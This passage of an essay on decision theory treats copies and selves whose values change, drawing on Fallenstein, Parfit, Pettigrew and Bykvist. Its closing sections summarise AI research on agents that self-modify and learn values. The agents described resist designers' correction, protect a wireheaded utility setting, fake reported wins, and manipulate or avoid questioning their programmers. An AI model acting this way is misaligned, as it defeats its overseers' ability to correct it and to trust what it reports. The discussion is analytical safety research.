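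### Simple updateless decision theory

*SUDT*, a LessWrong post by Benja Fallenstein, provides a compact way to set out such problems. The name is short for "simple updateless decision theory". One lists the possible worlds w and their probabilities P(w), the situations in which the agent might have to choose, and the actions available in each. The outcome o(w, π) includes everything the agent cares about that would happen in world w under policy π, and u is the utility of an outcome. The agent picks the policy with the highest value of

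Σ P(w) · u(o(w, π))

where the sum runs over the possible worlds. Nothing in the formula records whether the agent actually faces a given situation in a given world, so there is nowhere for it to update on finding itself in one. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, later presented "policy selection", the choice of whole policies, as one of two recent insights that pointed to promising research.

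In one of Fallenstein's examples, a powerful being called Omega makes a million copies of someone and tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, all the copies wake in green rooms. If it lands tails, one wakes in a green room and the rest in red ones. Omega asks everyone in a green room to guess how the coin landed. If they are right, humanity has a wonderful future, and if they are wrong, Omega destroys the world.

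The policy of guessing tails saves the world 99.9% of the time, so SUDT recommends it. But a person who wakes in a green room and updates will think heads is about 1,000 times as likely as tails. If she also takes total responsibility for the decision, she will guess heads, which saves the world only 0.1% of the time. A commenter replied that she doesn't have to guess heads if she remembers that she is only partly responsible. This works if she counts herself as one millionth responsible on heads, which exactly cancels the change in the odds.

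To apply SUDT to pallas's game, we need one possible world, one situation (standing at the computer) and two policies. The sum has only one term, with probability 1, so the better policy is the one whose outcome has the higher utility. The woman no longer has to estimate how likely she is to be a simulation. But before using the formula, she has to decide whether 1,000 more people with 0.2 each would make the outcome better, and depending on her answer, any verdict in the first table can follow.

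Fallenstein would not count this against the theory. A commenter complained that SUDT's answer to counterfactual mugging depended on the utility function, and suggested banning selfish utility functions or making people choose behind a "veil of ignorance" about who they were. Fallenstein replied that what an agent values is part of the decision problem, and that a decision theory shouldn't constrain it. Banning selfishness would rule out counting only one's own payoff, but it would still leave the choice between adding and averaging.

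### Updating when one's choice affects who exists

The commenter had also described someone who doesn't care what happens in worlds he isn't in, and who refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging even if he follows SUDT. Fallenstein accepted that this indifference can reproduce the effect of updating, but gave two reasons for not building it into the theory. One was personal. Fallenstein imagined being a merely possible person whose choices affected the real world, and found that such a person would still care about that world.

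The other reason was that indifference and updating are no longer equivalent when a choice affects whether one exists. The choice then depends on the utility of outcomes in which one doesn't exist, and ordinary updating does not use that utility.

In a sequel in February 2014, Fallenstein compared two rules that make this precise. Let m(w, π) measure how much the person making the decision exists in world w under policy π. Someone who updates maximises

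Σ P(w) · m(w, π) · u(o(w, π)) / Σ P(w) · m(w, π)

while someone who is indifferent to worlds without her maximises only the top half of the fraction. If m doesn't depend on the policy, the bottom half is the same for every policy, so the two rules make the same choice.

In pallas's game, m does depend on the policy. Suppose m counts the women at the computer and each contributes her own payoff. For "sim", dividing the total payoff by m gives the average, 0.201, and not dividing gives the sum, 201. Averaging and adding are then two ways of extending the same practice to choices that affect how many people exist. They rank policies the same way as long as the number of people is fixed.

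Fallenstein thought both rules were wrong because of a case in which they agree. You wake in 2100, and Omega hands you a box with a red button. Pressing it will cost you $1. (In Fallenstein's version it led to torture, but Fallenstein later agreed that a small loss would have made the point just as well.) Omega tells you that it gave you the box because either humanity is flourishing and it predicted that you would press the button, or humanity has died out and it predicted that you wouldn't. In any other case, it would have woken you without the box.

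Suppose humanity had an even chance of surviving, Omega's predictions are 99% reliable, survival is worth 1,000 to you, and the dollar is worth 1. If you update on having the box and intend to press the button, you will be 99% sure that humanity survived, so pressing is worth 990 − 1 = 989. If you don't intend to press it, you will be 99% sure that humanity died out, so not pressing is worth 10. You therefore press the button. You would make the same choice if you didn't care about worlds in which nobody hands you the box, since your chance of getting it is 1/2 under either policy.

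But pressing the button doesn't change humanity's chance of surviving, which is 1/2 either way. Judged in advance, the policy of pressing is worth 500 − 0.5 = 499.5 and the policy of not pressing is worth 500, so SUDT recommends not pressing. Fallenstein concluded that trying to update was hopeless in general and that one should choose updatelessly instead.

A commenter thought that pressing was still right for anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Another replied that you should ask which policy to commit to before the story begins. Committing to take one box leads the predictor to fill it, but committing to press the red button only affects whether Omega hands you the box in a good future or a bad one.

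This test is less decisive in pallas's game, because pressing "sim" actually creates people. Suppose the woman can commit before she reaches the computer, while she is sure that she is the original. If she cares only about the person with her present body, she will commit to "sim", since 1 is more than 0.9. The commenter with the global warming analogy agreed, but only for people who think that identity depends on physical continuity. If it depends on psychological continuity, the commenter said, a simulation has as much claim to be her as the original, so she shouldn't press "sim". That follows if she averages what her successors get. If she adds it up instead, she will still commit to "sim", as long as she thinks being a simulation with 0.2 is better than not existing.

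## A choice for successors whose values have changed

In pallas's game, the original and the copies all wanted the same kind of thing. If copying can change what people want, the chooser must also decide whose values to use in judging what each copy gets.

Suppose that tonight you must order either X or Y for every successor you will have tomorrow. A machine then tosses a fair coin. On heads, you will have one successor, who shares your present values and so rates X at 3 and Y at 1. On tails, you will have two successors, one who shares your present values and one who rates X at 0 and Y at 5. Nobody can change the order afterwards.

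By your present values, each X is worth 3 and each Y is worth 1, whoever gets it. Adding up the deliveries gives

X: ½ · 3 + ½ · (3 + 3) = 4.5

Y: ½ · 1 + ½ · (1 + 1) = 1.5

If you use each successor's own values instead, the sums are

X: ½ · 3 + ½ · (3 + 0) = 3

Y: ½ · 1 + ½ · (1 + 5) = 3.5

so you should order Y. But if you average the two successors on tails, X is better again.

| Whose values count | Across successors | X | Y | Better order |
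|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yours tonight | Sum | 4.5 | 1.5 | X |
| Yours tonight | Average | 3 | 1 | X |
| Each successor's own | Sum | 3 | 3.5 | Y |
| Each successor's own | Average | 2.25 | 2 | X |

The coin has a probability of 1/2 in every row, so no evidence about the coin explains the disagreement.

### Holding successors to present values

The best argument for using your present values is that you have no others to act on. If X is a donation to a cause you believe in, learning that a successor may lose interest in it doesn't make the cause less important.

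Parfit imagined someone who takes this view of his own future, in a story that Beck (1989) quotes in *Parfit and the Russians*. A young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years and wants to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. In middle age he does ask, and she refuses, because she made her promise to the young man and thinks he no longer exists. Parfit approves of her refusal.

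Pettigrew (2018) gives a milder version in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. Fernando's pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires. He would like that now, but he knows that by then he will want his children to have the money. If he opts in, he can't reverse the decision.

Present values seem a much worse guide when only tastes change. Pettigrew describes someone who prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays. If a friend offers on Monday to bring a tub on Friday, the person should obviously ask for chocolate. Pettigrew's brother joked about the opposite view, saying he didn't want to learn to like broccoli because he would end up eating it, and he hated it.

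Someone who judges by present values can reply that on Monday you want your Friday self to enjoy his ice cream, so your present values already take his taste into account. If X and Y are breakfasts, this reply implies that the table's first two rows should not value an X at 3 when it goes to someone who gets nothing from it. The reply doesn't apply to the Russian, who wants the peasants to have the land whether or not this will please his older self. So an agent told to use present values must first settle which of them depend on what the recipient wants.

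Beck raises a different objection to what the Russian does. On Parfit's account, promises belong to selves, so only the self who received a promise can release someone from it. But it also implies that one self's promise can't bind another, and the young man is signing away his older self's inheritance. The wife's promise may not bind her either, because Parfit says he remembers very little of his life twenty years earlier, and over a similar period she has probably become a new self too. Her marriage also rests on a promise, and if the young man has ceased to exist, she may be his widow. In any case, a man who loses his socialism still has many of his memories and character traits, so he should keep some right to release her.

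This makes it doubtful that the wife owes the young man her refusal. It does not show that he was wrong to want her refusal, since the arrangement works by his own values. But the successor who wants Y could similarly complain that you, with your different values, arranged for him to receive something he has no use for.

### Letting each successor be the judge

The best reason to go by the successors' values is that they will have to live with the order. Another reason is that some choices leave no stable preference to follow. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. He argues that only her feelings about a life while she is leading it count, so she should compare how she would feel about marriage when married with how she would feel about single life when single.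 If marriage would mildly disappoint her but single life would make her miserable, she should marry, even though she will regret it.

For the order, this suggests using each successor's own values. It leaves open whether to add up the results or average them, and the choice between X and Y depends on which is done.

It may also be unclear what it means for a successor to be well off. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist warned that we risk incoherence if preferences determine what is better for us and desires determine what is good for us. In a 2025 comment on his work, Moreno argues that well-being at a time is not a single concept and has to be divided into separate questions. She starts from Thomas Nagel's example of someone who prefers adventure to a quiet life when young but not when old. If she is right, an agent that aims at its successors' well-being must specify which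 of these questions it is asking.

Pettigrew has two objections to judging each moment by the values one has at that moment. One concerns Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. While writing, she would care a great deal about having written a book and little about the process. Once she finished, she would no longer care about having written it. She would never have what she wanted at the time she wanted it, yet it seems perfectly rational for her to write the novel.

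His other objection is that this standard makes it too easy to change one's values. Aneri must choose between a job in conservation, which she now values at 5, and one in the police, which she now values at 3. She expects police work to make her value conformity more, so that as an officer she would value the job at 10. In conservation her values would stay the same. If she judges each job by the values she would have in it, she should compare 10 with 5 and join the police. But someone who would accept any change in her values that gave her more of what she then wanted hardly seems to value anything now.

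Suppose a pill could make all your successors value X at 0 and Y at 5. The value of ordering Y would then rise from 3.5 to 7.5 by the sum, or from 2 to 5 by the average. If you go by your successors' own values, you should give them the pill. By the same reasoning, you would have even more reason to give them a pill that made them value breathing at 1,000.

Checking that the successors will approve afterwards doesn't help. Deborah, another of Pettigrew's characters, has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. She would much rather wait. But if she doesn't, she will probably love the child so much that she wouldn't swap them for any other, so she will be glad she didn't wait. Pettigrew discusses the same difficulty in work on nudges, which are small changes to how people encounter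 a choice. If people are asked afterwards whether a nudge was legitimate, they may say yes only because the nudge changed their values.

### Weighing past, present and future values

An agent could give weight to all of the standards instead of choosing one. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) considers the idea that someone has lived a most prudent life if he always acted to coordinate and satisfy his past, present and future desires as well as possible. Pettigrew develops a rule of this kind. In a later post, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes treating himself as a collective of selves with different values rather than as one unified person.

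His rule has two steps. In each possible state of the world, he takes a weighted average of the utilities that the person's past, present and future selves assign to what happens. He then takes the expected value of these averages:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s) · Σᵢ w(s, i) · u(s, i)

Here a is the act, P(s) is the person's present credence that state s will occur if they do a, u(s, i) is how good self i thinks the result is, and w(s, i) is the weight given to self i in state s. The weights in each state add up to one.

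The rule averages utilities but not credences. Pettigrew argues that a rational person's present credences already take account of what they know about their past and future ones, and that all the selves share the aim of getting the facts right. They share no such aim in what they value, so a self whose utilities are left out would have grounds for complaint. He defends averaging with a principle he calls minimal mutilation, which says that the collective's utilities should be no further from each member's than necessary. He shows that for any set of utilities that is not a weighted average of the members', some other set is closer to every member's.

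Suppose Aneri ignores her past selves, gives her present values a weight of w and gives her future values the remaining 1 − w. Joining the police is then worth 3w + 10(1 − w), and conservation is worth 5 whatever w is, so she should join the police if w is below 5/7.

This limits the appeal of easily satisfied values without removing it. If training would make Aneri value police work at 100, she would choose conservation only if she gave her present values more than 95/97 of the weight. The rule doesn't fix the weights, and including past values makes them even harder to choose. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, but now wants only to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. If her past values have enough weight, the rule could favor joining the band even though she no longer wants to be a musician.

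Pettigrew wrote the rule for a person with one successor at a time, but it can also cover the order for X or Y if each copy gets a weight. The weights in each world must add up to one, so a second successor leaves less weight for the others, as in an average. If you and your successors all count equally in each world, X scores 2.5 and Y about 1.7. Y is better only if you give the changed successor more than 4/7 of the weight on tails. Someone who adds up successors' utilities could instead mix the first and third rows of the table, and would order X as long as present values had a weight above 1/7.

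### A preference that depends on the description

The rule has a technical problem, which Pettigrew introduces with the example of a couple, Maura and Noni. A cinema is showing a film called *Washington*, which is either a biography of the president or a modern political drama. Maura assigns utility 3 to seeing the biography and −5 to seeing the drama, and is 75% confident that the film is the biography. Noni assigns −5 to the biography and 3 to the drama, and is 75% confident that it is the drama. Going therefore has an expected utility of ¾ · 3 − ¼ · 5 = 1 for each of them, and staying at home has 0, so both prefer to go.

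If the couple average these values, they should go. But if they first average their utilities for each film, both films get −1, and they should stay at home. So their joint preference depends on whether they describe the outing as "seeing *Washington*" or specify which film it is.

Pettigrew thinks the same thing can happen within one person. His example is a man deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. As he learns more about her, his feelings about each possibility will change, but at every stage he will value being her parent at 2. Not adopting is worth 1. When Pettigrew recalculates with her personality specified, adopting is worth 0, so the man should not adopt.

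This example doesn't quite work in the 2018 draft. The detailed sum includes a one in three chance that Sophie has the opposite personality from the one the man is by then certain she has. If the probabilities match his evidence, the detailed sum also comes to 2 and the preference doesn't change.

The problem can still arise if a successor's tastes are linked to facts he doesn't know. Suppose a machine always gives your successor a sealed box containing one of two flavours, and a taste for the other. He values the flavour he likes at 6 and the flavour he dislikes at −2, and he thinks the two are equally likely. He therefore values "opening the box" at 2, but if the description specifies which flavour is inside, he always values it at −2.

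Pettigrew's solution is to describe the possible outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or future self cares about. Adding more detail then makes no difference. This gives a definite answer of −2 for the sealed box, but the person choosing must know in advance what their successors will care about.

### Putting two selves on one scale

Ordering Y depends on the changed successor valuing it at 5. Y is better only if he values it at more than 4 when you add up the successors' own utilities, or more than 6 when you average them. So you need to know how strongly he wants Y compared with how strongly your other successors want X.

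A standard method measures the strength of one person's desires by the risks they will take. One assigns a number to the worst outcome and a higher number to the best, then scores each outcome in between by finding the gamble between the worst and the best that the person considers equally good. The first two numbers are arbitrary, so the desires of two selves are as hard to compare as those of the tea drinker and the coffee drinker.

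One possible rule sets the utility of everyone's worst outcome at 0 and of their best at 1. If X and Y were the two extremes for every one of your successors, the sum would favour X by 1 to 0.5. Pettigrew rejects this rule because a man who kept imagining more horrifying tortures would raise the utility it assigns to better outcomes, such as eating a lemon ice cream.

The economist John Harsanyi suggested imagining oneself in each person's place, with their values, and asking which position one would prefer. This may be hardest when values change most. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't know in advance what it would be like to be the self created by an experience that greatly changes their values.

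One could also look for things whose value has stayed the same. An officer might say that she likes chocolate and vanilla ice cream as much as she did before she joined the police. But a full description of eating chocolate ice cream as an officer includes being an officer, which she now values more. At most, then, the difference in value between chocolate and vanilla has stayed the same. This fixes the size of a unit on her value scales from before and after she joined, but not where zero is.

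Where we put zero on the utility scale matters in Aneri's case, as it did in pallas's game, because her choice determines who will exist. If we subtract 4 from all her utilities as an officer, her job is worth 6 instead of 10, and she should join the police only if her present values have a weight below 1/3, rather than 5/7. In the case of X and Y, the changed successor exists on tails whatever you order, so subtracting 4 from both of his utilities does not change what you should order.

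Pettigrew proposes comparing the change in an outcome's value with the difference in value between two outcomes. For instance, the officer might judge that police work with chocolate ice cream has risen in value by as much as chocolate used to exceed vanilla. Two judgements of this kind can fix both the unit and the zero. He thinks this is reasonable to ask of people, because they need only compare differences, not sense the absolute strength of a desire. But Aneri needs the answer before she becomes an officer, so she has to guess what her later self would say.

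### Caring only about the successor one approves of

The young Russian not only judges his older self by his present ideals but also tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think he has ceased to exist. This suggests a design that cares only about the successor whose values you approve of most, much as a closest continuer theory picks out one person as you. You would then care about the single successor on heads and the like-minded one on tails, so you would order X, by 3 to 1.

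An agent like this has no reason to give its successors easily satisfied values unless it approves of those values. It can also approve of someone whose values are better than its own. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness in everything and doesn't value frivolity at all, but he would like to be a little more like his friend Gail, who values both. If one of Giang's successors had Gail's outlook, he could choose the option that successor would want.

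The main objection is that successors whose values you don't approve of count for nothing. You would still order X even if a million people on tails wanted Y and only one wanted X. The million would all have your memories, and each would have as much at stake as the one you approve of. If you went by the successors' own values instead, even taking the average would favour Y once two people on tails wanted it.

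People's approval of their own values can also change when those values change. Pettigrew makes this point about Edna Ullmann-Margalit's suggestion that, roughly, people facing such choices should defer to their preferences about which preferences to have. Someone who prefers to be childless, and is glad to have that preference, may become a parent who prefers parenthood and is glad to prefer it. Their approval then doesn't help them choose between the two sets of values. It is also not obvious that the desires someone would like to have should take priority over the conflicting desires they do have.

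This design works badly for the Russian. His only successor will be the landowner, so if he has to care about whichever successor he approves of most, he must care about the landowner. If he refuses, he has nobody left to care about, though he still wants the peasants to have the land. He didn't sign the document for the sake of a successor's welfare, so the choice of successor can't explain why he signed it.

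### Agents that can choose their own utility functions

An artificial agent may be able to change its values directly. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that chooses its action and its next utility function at each step. The agent assigns each step a utility between 0 and 1 and discounts later steps. The results depend on which utility function it uses to judge the future and whether it foresees how a change would affect its behaviour.

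| Type of agent | Judges the future by | Attitude to changing itself | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have at the time | Favours some changes | Caring only about its own survival |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function, assuming it will go on choosing as it does now | Indifferent | Damaging itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its current utility function, predicting what its changed self would do | Avoids harmful changes | Resisting correction |

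Everitt and colleagues prove that the optimal choice for a hedonistic agent is to adopt a utility function that assigns 1 to everything. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the agent's total is then 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. In their example, a highly intelligent program plays chess by typing its moves and earns rewards for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to set its utility to 1 permanently. After that, it only has to stop anyone from undoing the change. If you judge by your successors' values, the pill that makes them value breathing at 1,000 appeals to you for the same reason.

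A realistic agent would leave the bug alone, because a future self that was equally happy with every position would play worse chess, and the agent cares about that now. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it later switches to will do equally well by its original utility function. This holds for every optimal policy, even if the agent breaks ties at random. An earlier result by Hibbard showed only that at least one optimal policy makes no changes.

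The proof assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself would do. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened, since that would change what the agent observes, not what it values.

The realistic agent's stability is a problem if its original values were wrong, because it will resist its designers' attempts to correct them. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns, it has an incentive to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. This is like freezing one's values before being copied, except that the frozen values may be mistakes. Judging by present values therefore keeps an agent from adopting better values as well as easily satisfied ones.

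### Learning values without choosing the lesson

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) looked for a way to let an agent learn new values without giving it a reason to manipulate what it learns. For example, an agent that learns by questioning people could ask leading questions, wait until people were tired, or bribe them for the answers it wanted.

His example is a dark joke about an agent that thinks there is a 50% chance that baking cakes is right and a 50% chance that killing people is. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which is right before it acts. Its present mixture of values makes one cake worth ½ and three deaths worth 1½. If it asks, it will do whatever they say, which by those same values has an expected worth of ½ · ½ + ½ · 1½ = 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which is worth 1½, so it chooses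 not to ask.

The agent has used the values it had before hearing the answer to judge what it would do afterward. If it instead uses the values it would have by then, asking is worth ½ · 1 + ½ · 3 = 2, so it asks.

But this correction isn't enough if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it knows that the programmers will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, which is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it keeps its present mixture and expects 1½ from causing three deaths, so it again prefers not to ask. If cakes were the easier option, it would try very hard to get the programmers to confirm that cakes were right.

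Armstrong proposes a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. For any possible utility function u and any action a, the agent's expected credence that u is correct after doing a must equal its present credence. An agent that knows it will hear "cake" must therefore already believe that cakes are right, so it gains nothing by not asking. Likewise, someone who expects ordinary evidence to make them more confident of a claim should already be more confident of it.

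The condition also has to hold given any particular fact. Suppose an agent thinks two options are equally likely to be right. It can make three of one or one of the other, and it will learn which is easier before it acts. On average, it expects to make 1½ of the right thing. If it then learns that the right option is the harder one, it will expect to make only 1. This doesn't change its average credence in either option, but it would still rather not be told. Armstrong found it unclear how to build an agent that met the full condition, or whether the condition was too strong to be useful.

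This approach treats new values as discoveries about which values were right all along. That may suit an agent learning from its programmers, but not your successors on tails, who disagree about X and Y without disagreeing about any fact. There may be no correct answer for either of them to discover.

Armstrong's other proposal doesn't need a correct answer. When the agent changes from a utility function u to a new one, v, it adjusts its total so that the change itself brings no gain or loss:

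new total = v − E(v, if the change happens) + E(u, if it doesn't)

where E is the expected value, and constants from earlier changes stay in the total. To make the last term meaningful, the signal for the change passes through a device that has a tiny chance of blocking it for good. Suppose the agent expects to achieve 3 by its old values if the change fails, and 5 by its new values if it succeeds. It subtracts 5 and adds 3, so it expects 3 either way. Values that gave it 1,000 for breathing would be no more attractive, because it would subtract the 1,000. Armstrong proves that such an agent pursues u until the change and v afterwards, and never gains by causing or preventing the change.

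The drawback of this indifference is that the agent doesn't plan for its changed self at all. Armstrong acknowledges that it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a very small gain now. It might also neglect the machinery that updates its values, or build other agents without that machinery. If you were such an agent, you would order X even if you preferred it to Y by only a hundredth of a unit and your changed successor valued Y at a million units.
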